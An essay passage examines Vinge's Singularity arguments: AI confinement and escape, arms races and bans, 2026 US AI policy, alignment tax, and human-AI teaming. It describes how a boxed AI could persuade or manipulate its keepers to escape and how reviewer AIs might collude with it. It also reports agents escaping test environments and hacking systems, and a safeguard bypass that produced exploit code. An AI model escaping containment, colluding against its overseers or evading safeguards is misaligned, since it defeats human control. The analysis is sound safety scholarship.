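Extra time to think also helps less without new information. A chess player who had a century for each move would beat almost anyone who had an hour, because everything that matters is on the board. A prisoner can't see its jailers' budget or hear them discuss its last message, and more thinking won't reveal either. It can prepare for many kinds of jailer, but it can learn which kind it has only from what they tell it. Max More, a philosopher and one of the leading extropians, raised a related objection about science, where even very fast minds have to wait for experiments to finish.

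### What the escape depends on

Vinge's thought experiment takes four things for granted:

- The prisoner wants to leave.
- It can send messages out.
- The jailers act on its advice.
- It knows enough about the outside world for the advice to work as it intends.

Vinge's argument assumes that the confined mind wants to leave. He asks readers to "imagine yourself" locked in a house, and nearly every human being would want to get out. A machine might not, because if a mind built from scratch could lack human violence, as Vinge hoped, it could also lack the human love of liberty. It might not have wishes at all. Drexler thought that a system for automated engineering probably wouldn't need to resemble a person, and he described one proposal in which many simple specialist programs would sell services to one another.

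But a machine can have a reason to leave without resenting its confinement. If its task is to cure a disease, it may conclude that it would make faster progress with its own laboratory, and getting out would then be a step towards the cure. Vinge didn't make this argument in the essay, but it supports his premise better than an appeal to human feelings does. It applies to any machine that plans ahead towards a goal it could pursue better from outside.

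Confinement might also make a mind hostile. A 2009 blog discussion of the *leakproof singularity*, the idea of raising AI in isolation, includes the argument that such a mind would probably regard people as its jailers and be "unlikely to be well-disposed towards us". This is plausible, but it has the same weakness as Vinge's premise, because it assumes a machine would feel about captivity as a person does.

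Vinge's prisoner has a limited channel to the outside, and the limit determines how many different messages the prisoner can send. If it can answer only yes or no, the jailers can plan a response to each answer in advance. Twenty such answers allow more than a million combinations, and nobody could plan for everything that might fit on a single page. Even one word can have large consequences if someone is waiting to act on it. For example, an engineer who wrongly says yes when asked whether a bridge is safe to open could kill people.

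The jailers built the machine to get its advice, so they have strong reason to act on it. They could check the advice first, but how well they can do this depends on what they asked for. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, so nobody has to trust whoever wrote it. A plan for a country's electricity grid is much harder to check, because its safety depends on everything that happens once people rely on it. Jailers who could work all that out themselves would have less need of the machine. The jailers would also be badly short of time, because the machine could put ten thousand years of thought into its plan in under four days, which no team of human reviewers could match.

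The jailers would have to get this right every time. Suppose each piece of advice had an independent one in a hundred chance of setting the prisoner free. The chance of an escape would be about 63 per cent after a hundred pieces of advice and about 95 per cent after three hundred. Real jailers might become more careful after a near miss, or get used to good advice and check it less closely. Either way, one safe consultation is not much evidence that the arrangement will survive years of routine use.

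Drexler's checks and balances suggest an answer that Vinge did not consider, which is to have equally fast machines review the confined mind's advice. This removes the million-fold speed gap, but people then have to trust the reviewers. If people know how to build fast minds that they can trust, they could have built the confined mind that way and would hardly need to confine it. If they don't know how, the reviewers might side with the confined mind. Drexler would presumably reply that several imperfect systems of different designs are unlikely to fail in the same way. That argument works well for accidental faults, which have no reason to coincide, but it is less reassuring for minds that can communicate and might gain something by cooperating.

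A human prisoner also starts out knowing what houses are and what might tempt a guard. A mind that had learned nothing about people would struggle to write them a persuasive message. One objection to isolation in the blog discussion is that it might produce an intelligence so alien that people could barely interact with it. More time would not solve this for a weakly superhuman mind, because nobody can work out English by thought alone. But jailers who want advice about medicine have to tell the mind about medicine, and giving useful advice on most human problems requires knowing a good deal about people. Present-day language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they already know far more about their makers than this kind of isolation would allow.

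The argument that a confined mind would escape is therefore strongest when its keepers want broad advice on human affairs and intend to follow it, because they must then give it both knowledge of people and a way to influence events. The argument is weakest when the mind knows little about people and is asked only narrow questions whose answers its keepers can check.

### Impractical or impossible?

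Vinge called confinement "intrinsically impractical", a weaker claim than calling it impossible. An impractical prison might hold its prisoner but cost too much, demand more discipline than people have, or defeat the purpose of keeping the prisoner. His argument depends on the mind giving advice to people outside, so it doesn't show that a mind with no channel to the outside would escape. The word "intrinsically" makes sense if the problem is what the jailers want, because they built the mind to use what it produces.

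Computer scientists already knew a smaller version of this difficulty. In 1973 Butler Lampson described the "confinement problem", which is how to stop a program from leaking the private data it processes. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) builds on his idea to define a contained machine as one that leaks no classified information, either while computing its results or through the results themselves. If the machine is completely imprisoned in a virtual world, all information about the real world counts as classified. It then can't help with any real-world problem, because it would need some of that information.

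The philosopher David Chalmers had already pointed out this dilemma in *The Singularity* (2010), where he discussed a "leakproof" singularity. He proposed restricting advanced AI to simulated worlds at first, until people understood how it tended to behave. But he also judged that a system which let no information out "is impossible, or at least pointless", as quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). Even watching the simulation lets information out, because the watchers learn from what they see and may act on it. If nobody watched, the makers would get nothing from the machine.

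A simulated world weakens two of Vinge's assumptions. The prisoner would know little about the real outside, and if it never realised there was one, it could not want to go there. Both advantages last only until the prisoner works out where it is, and the jailers would lose them as soon as they asked for help with a problem in our world. Chalmers himself did not expect a virtual world to hold a superintelligence that wanted to leave. His proposal is more useful for studying a mind before anyone relies on it, although a mind may behave differently once it has more to gain.

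A confined machine could be useful without being very dangerous, because some valuable answers would give it little influence. A proof of an old conjecture might delight mathematicians but change little else for years, whereas a plan to reorganise a country's banks would affect millions of people at once. Jailers who asked only for things like the proof could get something worthwhile at fairly low risk. But they would give up much of what makes a superhuman adviser attractive, and Vinge had good reason to doubt that everyone would accept that. He expected the same pressure for a more useful machine to defeat the other form of confinement he considered, rules built into the machine's mind.

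People have sometimes failed to confine even a human opponent. In 2002 Yudkowsky played a confined AI in two text conversations with people who had been sure they would never release it. Both released it, though he did not publish what was said. In December 2026 Reuters, in its account of a Bloomberg report on planned European Commission investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, said both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Confinement can therefore fail even with machines much less capable than those Vinge imagined.

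Some later writers have tried to show that confinement is impossible in principle. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argued that strict containment would require a procedure for deciding whether any given program will harm people, and that no such procedure can exist. *On Controllability of AI* notes that their proof holds only for arbitrary programs, so people might still be able to show that a particular program is safe.

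Bostrom's view in *Superintelligence* (2014) was closer to Vinge's. He distinguished physical barriers from limits on what information gets out, and he thought physical barriers were worth having as an extra precaution. He saw the people who would talk to the machine as the weak point, because a superintelligence might well be able to persuade or manipulate them. He also accepted that stricter confinement makes the machine less useful. He considered confinement and other limits on what a machine can do to be temporary aids at best, which might help during development while people worked on the harder problem of giving it the right goals.

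Vinge's argument does not rule out confining a superhuman mind temporarily to learn about it, which is much the same purpose Drexler had intended isolation to serve for assemblers. Even a week's confinement would be worthwhile if the captors could find out in that time what the mind wanted. At Vinge's ratio, though, the mind would have the equivalent of about 19,000 years in that week to work out what they hoped to hear.

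## Why did he expect bans and built-in rules to fail?

Vinge expected a ban on superhuman machines to fail because some rival would build them anyway, and he expected safety rules inside the machines to fail because a rival would leave them out. In both cases he assumed that people compete and will not leave a large advantage to their competitors. That assumption is reasonable but weaker than he supposed, because competitors can sometimes check on one another and some advantages are not worth having.

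In a few sentences of the 1993 essay, Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings such compelling economic, military and even artistic advantages that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He contrasted this with Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*, in which the law forbids "a machine in the form of the mind of man". He expected bans to fail even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, presumably because each would also fear the others. In September 2005 he still saw very good arguments that banning forms of research was futile.

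Vinge's example of built-in rules was Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, under which a robot may not harm a human being, must obey orders and must protect itself, in that order of priority. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than "the unfettered versions", so competition would favour the more dangerous machines. This argument depends on the technical claim that safety reduces ability, as well as on the premise about competition. Vinge offered no evidence for the technical claim, but it is plausible. For example, a robot that may never injure anyone can't perform surgery unless someone writes an exception, and a clever machine might misuse that exception.

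### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a market worth 100 to the winner. Each can build a safe system or a stronger, unsafe one. The unsafe system always beats the safe one. If both developers build the same kind, each has an equal chance of winning and can expect 50 from the market on average. If an unsafe system wins, there is a one in ten chance of a disaster that harms both developers equally. The table shows what one developer can expect on average.

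| Own system / rival's system | Disaster costs each developer 200 | Disaster costs each developer 800 | Disaster costs each 200, and its maker pays a further 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe / safe | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Unsafe / safe | 80 | 20 | −40 |
| Safe / unsafe | −20 | −80 | −20 |
| Unsafe / unsafe | 30 | −30 | −30 |

When each developer loses 200 in a disaster, the unsafe system is the better choice whatever the rival does. It brings 80 instead of 50 against a safe rival, and 30 instead of −20 against an unsafe one. Both developers therefore build unsafe systems and get 30 each, although they would get 50 each if both built safe ones. This prisoner's dilemma is the situation Vinge described.

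If the disaster is worse, with a loss of 800, a developer that expects its rival to build a safe system should now build one too. But if it expects an unsafe system from its rival, it still does better by building an unsafe one too, because the disaster is just as likely either way and it might win the market. So Vinge was partly right that fear wouldn't be enough, since frightened competitors also need a reason to trust each other.

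Liability works better in this example because whoever caused the disaster pays for it. With a payment of 1,200, the safe system is the better choice against either kind of rival. But the expected payment has to be larger than the prize, and a court can't collect it from a bankrupt company or after human extinction.

Verification removes the reward for cheating. A developer that secretly switches to an unsafe system gets 80 only while its rival stays safe. If inspectors catch the switch and the rival can respond before the race ends, the cheater gets 30, which is less than it would have gotten by keeping its promise. A hard takeoff might not leave enough time for detection and response.

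*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which AI developers choose how much safety to give up. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster).

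If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*), and if this value is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions.

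When µ is 1, a team gains as much from dropping all precautions as it would from going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. Two fully hostile teams then face a 50 per cent risk of disaster, and five face an 80 per cent risk. If the two teams mind each other's success only half as much, the risk falls to zero. If the two hostile teams instead learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut precautions. Inspectors would therefore do better to report on a developer's precautions than on its capability.

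Vinge's prediction holds under only some of the model's conditions. Competition doesn't reduce safety when skill matters much more than carelessness, or when rivals don't greatly mind losing. Few developers would consider a rival's success as bad as human extinction, which suggests that enmity should usually be well below 1. But the teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, and a real developer that overestimated its system's safety would cut more corners.

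### Restraint in other technologies

Vinge wrote only about automation, but several bans on other useful or powerful technologies have held fairly well, which suggests that competition is not always as strong as he thought.

The record on biological weapons is mixed. The United States gave up its offensive programme in 1969, and the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against such weapons while secretly expanding its own. Vinge would have predicted this cheating, but it gave the Soviet Union no decisive advantage. According to one explanation cited in *Information Hazards in AI Races*, people have rarely used these weapons, despite a weak treaty, because they are quite likely to infect the user.

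Most countries have gone without nuclear weapons despite the large advantage they give, but this restraint came after the first bomb, and Vinge was concerned with the first superhuman machine. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine did. Treaties, inspections, alliances and the difficulty of making the material for a bomb all helped limit their spread.

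Dozens of countries preemptively banned human cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has credibly shown a cloned child since. But a cloned child would bring its makers little money and no military power, so the temptation was never very strong.

Bans seem to work best when the banned thing offers little benefit, endangers its user or requires something rare. Superhuman AI would offer large benefits, so a ban on it would have to rely on the danger to its makers and on control of the computer chips they need.

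### What governments did in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's two newest AI models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day.

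The order followed a report that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produce exploit code. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models the company tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Withdrawing Fable 5 had therefore left this particular ability available through other models.

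The episode shows that a government can take a commercial model away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, which is more power than Vinge's remark about laws might suggest. But the order restricted access to finished models and did not stop anyone from developing new ones. It was also meant to keep a powerful technology from foreigners, which is a form of competition. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the real motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of its models. If so, the order is weak evidence of what a government would do if it were truly afraid of a machine.

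Some commentators expected the effect Vinge had described. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that American limits could slow American companies and let Chinese rivals win, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* argued that the limits gave other countries a strong incentive to build their own models. A 19-day suspension was too short to test these forecasts. Models that anyone can download are even harder to restrict, because developers lose control once they publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

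OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June it limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in July it received approval for a broad launch. Adam Conner argued in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amounted to compulsory licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any such requirement. Four months after that order, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the government had still not published its framework. Without seeing the rules, developers can't be sure that their rivals face the same ones, and a shared rule was the main thing that might have reassured them.

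A coalition of advocacy groups, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), asked the Senate in September for binding standards set by the government, because voluntary openness goes only as far as companies allow. By early December Congress had three proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with tests for advanced models and the power to block dangerous ones. They differ as follows:

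- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the two-developer race requires, because it combines verification with liability. It would also let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow, which would restrict development as well as release. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt almost immediately.

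None of this would bind a developer in China. Binding one would take an agreement between the two governments, and neither could check that the other was keeping its promises until they had agreed on what to inspect.

### The case for an international halt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early Singularity enthusiast who had long since become alarmed by it, and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would pursue goals its makers never chose and would kill everyone, including the makers. The winner of the two-developer race would then lose everything along with the loser. A developer with an unsafe rival would gain nothing by being unsafe too, and one with a safe rival would lose its own 50.

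Vinge himself supplied part of this argument. He insisted that a superhuman machine would not be humankind's tool, and a country can hardly count on a military advantage from a machine that doesn't serve it. His claim about the advantages of "every advance in automation" is much more convincing for the steps leading to a superhuman machine than for the machine itself.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose that countries agree to stop, gather powerful AI chips into monitored facilities and outlaw research into more efficient methods. They would set the limit low, at about eight of the best chips of 2024, and they want governments to be willing to destroy a data centre that breaks the agreement. The halt would bind all companies at once, so it would not depend on their being virtuous.

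The best reply is that people who would never knowingly enter such a race may enter it by mistake. Developers and governments disagree widely about the danger, and those who put the chance of disaster at one in ten still see a prize to win. Each new model before the disastrous one may be profitable, and nobody can say in advance which model will be too strong. A halt would have to begin before the danger was obvious and might have to last for decades, while better methods reduced the number of chips a cheat needed. If the halt broke down, the least cautious developer could be in the lead, which is the result Vinge predicted for any ban.

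This reply shows only that a halt would be hard to keep, not that it would be impossible. Governments don't have to share Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty to prefer one, because even a modest chance of human extinction could make mutual restraint the best outcome for each, provided each could see that the others were complying. Training the most advanced models takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which are easier to find than the secret military laboratories that worried Vinge. Chips can still be diverted, though. In December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. Hashim and colleagues report that he said he had not known about it. Destroying another nuclear power's data centre would also risk a war, so a halt would need inspections good enough that nobody had to carry out that threat.

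Vinge's claim that the Singularity will happen if it can is too strong. His narrower point about bans is easier to defend, because a ban that does not bind a major competitor may only change who reaches the Singularity first.

### Do rules make a weaker machine?

AI researchers call the ability a model loses through safety training a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *SAVeR²* (2026) defines the tax on reasoning as the drop in a model's performance on harmless tasks, such as mathematics and coding, after safety training. In these terms, Vinge's technical claim amounts to saying that any rules strict enough to be safe carry a substantial tax.

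Some experiments support him. *Safety Tax* (2025) examined models that first learn to reason step by step and then receive safety training. The reasoning training made them less safe, and the safety training restored their safety but lowered their reasoning ability. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two sets of safety examples, in which better safety came with a greater loss of general ability. It also reports earlier findings that models lost some skill at translation and reading comprehension after training on human feedback.

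The size of the tax depends on the method, however. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several ways to reduce it, such as leaving the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning unchanged during safety training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added synthetic text to a model's initial training data and found only a marginal effect on general ability. It also notes that developers are more likely to adopt safety methods with few drawbacks, so it aims to keep the drawbacks small enough that developers will use these methods despite the competition Vinge described. A survey of the wider evidence, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

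These results weaken Vinge's claim but don't refute it. He was talking about rules strict enough to make a superhuman mind safe, and no present method is known to achieve that. A mild rule may have little effect on a system's abilities because it forbids very little.

Fable 5 shows how stricter limits can make a model less useful. Much of its protection comes from separate programs that screen requests and pass suspicious ones to a weaker model. These limits are not built into the model itself, but they restrict customers in much the same way as built-in rules would. At launch they blocked almost all questions about biology. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), better screening had cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85 per cent. The remaining limits still made Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research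 and drug development. Vinge's argument is strongest in fields like these, where useful and dangerous knowledge overlap.

Fortune (2026) reported a customer backlash against Fable 5's hidden restrictions on helping to develop advanced AI, after which Anthropic apologised and made them visible. Vinge expected competition to favour unfettered machines. In this case, Anthropic sold the more restricted model, Fable 5, to the public and kept Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a small group of trusted partners.

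Rules can also make a model more attractive. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a small model trained on human preferences to those of a model without that training that was more than a hundred times larger. More recent commercial evidence is indirect. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Investors still valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). This shows that a company can keep some principles and still prosper, but investors may have been paying for the models' abilities and merely tolerating the principles.

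A business will pay for an assistant that follows instructions and doesn't delete the business's files, because those rules make the product more useful to it. It has much less reason to pay for a rule that protects strangers from a rare catastrophe, since a rival product without that rule would work just as well almost every day.

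## Is amplifying human intelligence a safer route?

Vinge argued against bans, confinement and built-in rules, so he looked for a path to the Singularity that would let people keep some influence. He proposed intelligence amplification (IA), which he thought was probably much easier than building a superhuman AI. He also hoped to show that it was safer, but decided he couldn't. Since then, machines have improved far faster than people, and the current case for enhancing people mostly depends on halting AI development first.

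### Starting with a mind that already works

Vinge expected intelligence amplification (IA) to be easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing because "in humans, the hardest development problems have already been solved". The machine's builder must find out what people really are and then make a machine that is all of that, while someone who starts with a person can use abilities that nobody understands. An optician, for example, can improve a patient's sight without knowing how the brain recognises a face.

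Vinge also thought that intelligence amplification (IA) was already happening, although most of its developers did not see their work as IA. In his view, every improvement in finding or sharing information raised human intelligence a little above its natural level. He guessed that someone with a PhD and a good computer workstation, even an offline one, could get top marks on any existing written intelligence test.

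But a thing that works isn't always easy to improve. Horses already worked, and people still learned to travel faster by building locomotives. Brains are especially hard to experiment on because nobody can copy one, try a change on the copy and discard the copy if the change goes wrong. AI researchers, meanwhile, didn't need the understanding Vinge thought they would. They train large networks on human writing and then see what the networks can do, which is close to what Vinge described at the symposium.

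One of his precedents is also less comforting than he made it sound. The chemist Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that biological life began as an adjunct to a more primitive, crystalline kind, then eventually took over and no longer needed the crystals. If IA followed that pattern, machines would start out helping people and eventually replace them. Vinge's other precedent, the biologist Lynn Margulis's view that mutualism drives evolution, is closer to what he hoped for.

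### The projects and what became of them

Vinge listed several projects that computer scientists could start at once:

- He wanted programs that used human intuition on problems people usually left to machines, such as "hill climbing", where a program seeks the best solution through many small improvements. The online game Foldit did this for the shapes of proteins, and in 2011 its players worked out the structure of a viral enzyme that had puzzled scientists for years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold later predicted most protein shapes without any players.
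- In art, he wanted people and computers to merge their abilities, which he thought went beyond labour-saving tools. People can now describe a picture and have a program draw it, though the program does more of the work than he seems to have imagined.
- He wanted decision-support systems to be less like oracles, with the user guiding the program as much as the program informed the user. Present chatbots allow this, if the user knows enough to guide them.
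- He wanted group software to treat a team as a "combination organism" that kept its focus and separated people's expertise from their egos. Shared documents and video calls are now ordinary, but meetings still have egos in them. Vinge warned that in politics such software would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.
- He wanted people to reach computers and networks without sitting at a desk, and smartphones have achieved this completely.
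- He wanted people to use the internet as a combined human and machine tool, and thought it might bring about the Singularity before anything else on the list. It now connects most of humanity, but it has not "woken up".

He also suggested that tournaments admit teams of humans and computers at chess, which became the most informative of his experiments.

Other projects involved the body, such as connecting artificial limbs to nerves, which Vinge thought would be a step towards direct communication with the brain. Even a simple brain link of 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick from menus. A link through the optic nerve might carry about 1 megabit per second, but it would need a vast web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding such a link without giving up any of the brain's existing paths would be harder still, so he suggested having the electrodes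 in place while an embryo's brain was forming, and trying this in animals.

In 2025 Jia Liu's laboratory at Harvard did something very similar, placing a soft mesh of electrodes on the developing brains of tadpole embryos. The mesh spread through each brain as the brain grew, and recorded its activity without noticeably harming the tadpole. It did not give the animals the extra senses or "interesting intellectual abilities" that Vinge hoped such work might eventually produce.

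### What he said about safety

Vinge didn't claim that IA was a safer alternative to AI, though some summaries of the essay present it that way. In the NASA text, he wrote that he was not proposing that AI research be "ignored or less funded", because advances in either field would often help the other. In the shorter version, which he annotated in 2003, he wrote only that he did not want it ignored. He asked people to recognise that research on networks and interfaces was as profound as AI, and potentially as wild.

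Vinge wrote that he had hoped the discussion would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity", but he was sure only that people should consider his proposals, which might give them more options.

One of Vinge's informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite". In the shorter version, Vinge makes this point as his own. If a few hundred people became far more intelligent than everyone else, nobody outside the group could easily tell whether its advice was honest, and the group could use its advantage to stay ahead. Its members would also keep the human habit of seeing competition as deadly, which a mind built from scratch might lack. Vinge was not sure that including everyone would solve the problem. In the NASA text, he added that even an internet that woke up together with all mankind could look like a nightmare,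 and cited Michael Swanwick's novel *Vacuum Flowers*, in which a group mind has absorbed the population of Earth.

In a September 2005 talk, Vinge was more favourable to intelligence amplification (IA). He said that thousands of researchers were already working on it, many of whom never thought about the Singularity. He suggested that IA might let researchers keep up as the runaway approached. Even if this didn't slow the transition, people could still think about it and exercise some control. The internet could also let very large numbers of thoughtful people follow events and perhaps offer "safe counsel".

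Vinge still considered his friend Mike Gannis's warning about inherited human aggression a valid "gotcha" that any analysis of intelligence amplification (IA) should take into account, and he offered two remedies. He argued that since nobody could ban secret military research on IA, governments and others should strongly encourage public research. He also argued that as many people as possible should benefit, because he considered humanity as a whole to be a greater-than-human source of wisdom already.

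Public research would make it harder for one army to gain a large secret lead, but the army could read the published results too. Wide access is the better remedy for a sinister elite, provided it comes quickly. If the first users gain a large advantage and everyone else waits ten years for access, the elite will have time to entrench itself. Neither remedy removes the aggression. At best, wide access means aggressive people face others of similar ability, roughly as they do now.

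The argument about keeping up also depends on how people use their tools. A researcher who approves whatever a machine produces, without understanding and correcting its work, only appears to be keeping up. A hard takeoff would leave researchers little time to correct the work or even approve it.

### Does a human still help a chess engine?

Vinge had asked how a person might use a strong chess program "to get something even better". In his 2003 notes, he added that Good had proposed human–computer chess teams in the 1965 paper. "Something even better" is a demanding standard. A review of chess research, *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), expresses the difference with two formulas, where P stands for performance:

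- Augmentation = P(team) − P(human)
- Synergy = P(team) − the higher of P(human) and P(machine)

Vinge wanted synergy, but a human-computer team can have augmentation without it. An amateur with a strong chess program will play far better than the amateur alone, so augmentation is positive. If the amateur sometimes overrules the program and is usually wrong, the team will play worse than the program alone, so synergy is negative.

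Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-ranked player, organised the first well-known experiment with human–computer teams in León, Spain, in 1998, and called it Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he recalled beating Veselin Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. When each man had a computer, they drew 3–3. The machines had cancelled Kasparov's advantage in calculating tactics, and ChessBase's *The Sunday treat* notes that Topalov used the program Fritz efficiently in defence. The computer therefore helped the weaker player more, but the match didn't test whether either team was better than Fritz alone.

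A 2005 "freestyle" tournament came closer to doing so, because it admitted any combination of people and computers. According to Kasparov, teams of humans and machines dominated even the strongest computers, and the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs with three computers. Kasparov thought they had beaten grandmasters and more powerful hardware because they were good at directing their machines.

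*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) states that the freestyle teams of 2005 to 2008 outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who studies chess, found a less clear advantage. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 freestyle performances and about as many by computers playing alone. The freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places for how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but their mistakes were slightly larger on average than the computers'.

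People also differed in how well they used engines. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same players in three kinds of tournament: ordinary chess, "centaur" chess with engines at hand, and engine chess, where people only choose and tune the programs. In the tournaments with engines, skill at working with engines predicted who would win, and skill at ordinary chess no longer did. The two skills were unrelated or even negatively related, which explains how two amateurs could beat grandmasters. The study shows that one person may run an engine better than another, but it does not show that a person adds something to an engine that is already running well.

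The best recent evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, describes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) how he used to outthink the programs. In one game, the engines of the time favoured a line that left White a pawn ahead, but Black could then block the position and draw. Edwards saw that a different move kept the rooks on the board and led to a win.

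Engines built on neural networks have made such chances rare. In the championship final, Edwards tried to force Sergey Osipov's pawn down the board by slow manoeuvring, and took 37 moves to push it to one square. He believed he could drive it further, but not before the rule allowing a draw after 50 moves with no capture or pawn move took effect, so he tried another plan and the game was drawn. He won the title with only two wins, one of them due to his opponent's clerical error.

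*Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) recorded 126 draws and ten wins in the next final, all ten because one player had died. Ten people shared the title. In the following year's report, Tani (2026) wrote that 54 per cent of the games in the 34th final had finished, "unfortunately all in draws!"

The large number of draws doesn't prove that the humans add nothing, because chess between two nearly perfect players may end in a draw anyway. Testing this would require playing these teams against the same engines on the same hardware with no human in charge. Few researchers have made such comparisons. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* found that only seven of its 84 main studies dealt with synergy. The review argues that once a machine is much better at choosing moves, a person has few chances to improve its choice and many to spoil it. People may still be useful for selecting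 the engine, setting its goals and handling exceptions.

*Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) quotes the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years, because the human would soon be only a liability. A commenter objected that chess, with its limited options and no hidden information, is a poor guide to the rest of life. Gwern replied that Kasparov and the economist Tyler Cowen should then not have drawn general lessons from chess when human-machine teams were winning. The objection applies equally to both sides' use of chess, so the evidence has to come from other kinds of work.

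Chess engines have also improved how people play without them. Researchers extracted ideas unknown in human play from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and showed examples to four elite grandmasters. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* reports that the grandmasters then played better without the program, though they remained far weaker than it.

### Human–AI teams in other work

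In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis on whether people and AI work better together. They pooled 370 results from 106 earlier experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. To compare results from different tasks, they reported the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

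As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the findings, teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.23). The team outperformed both when the person was better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but adding a person made the result worse when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent and the team 69 per cent. The team did worse than the AI alone because the people weren't good at deciding when to trust it.

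Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. Teams again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The two analyses share hardly any studies, so the pattern doesn't depend on one generation of systems.

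Results varied widely around the average, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different sub-tasks. They caution that this is only a correlation, but a causal link is plausible because a person doing a separate part of the job has fewer chances to overrule the AI when its judgment is better. If the 2024 pattern holds, synergy will become rarer as AI improves, because people will outperform AI at fewer tasks.

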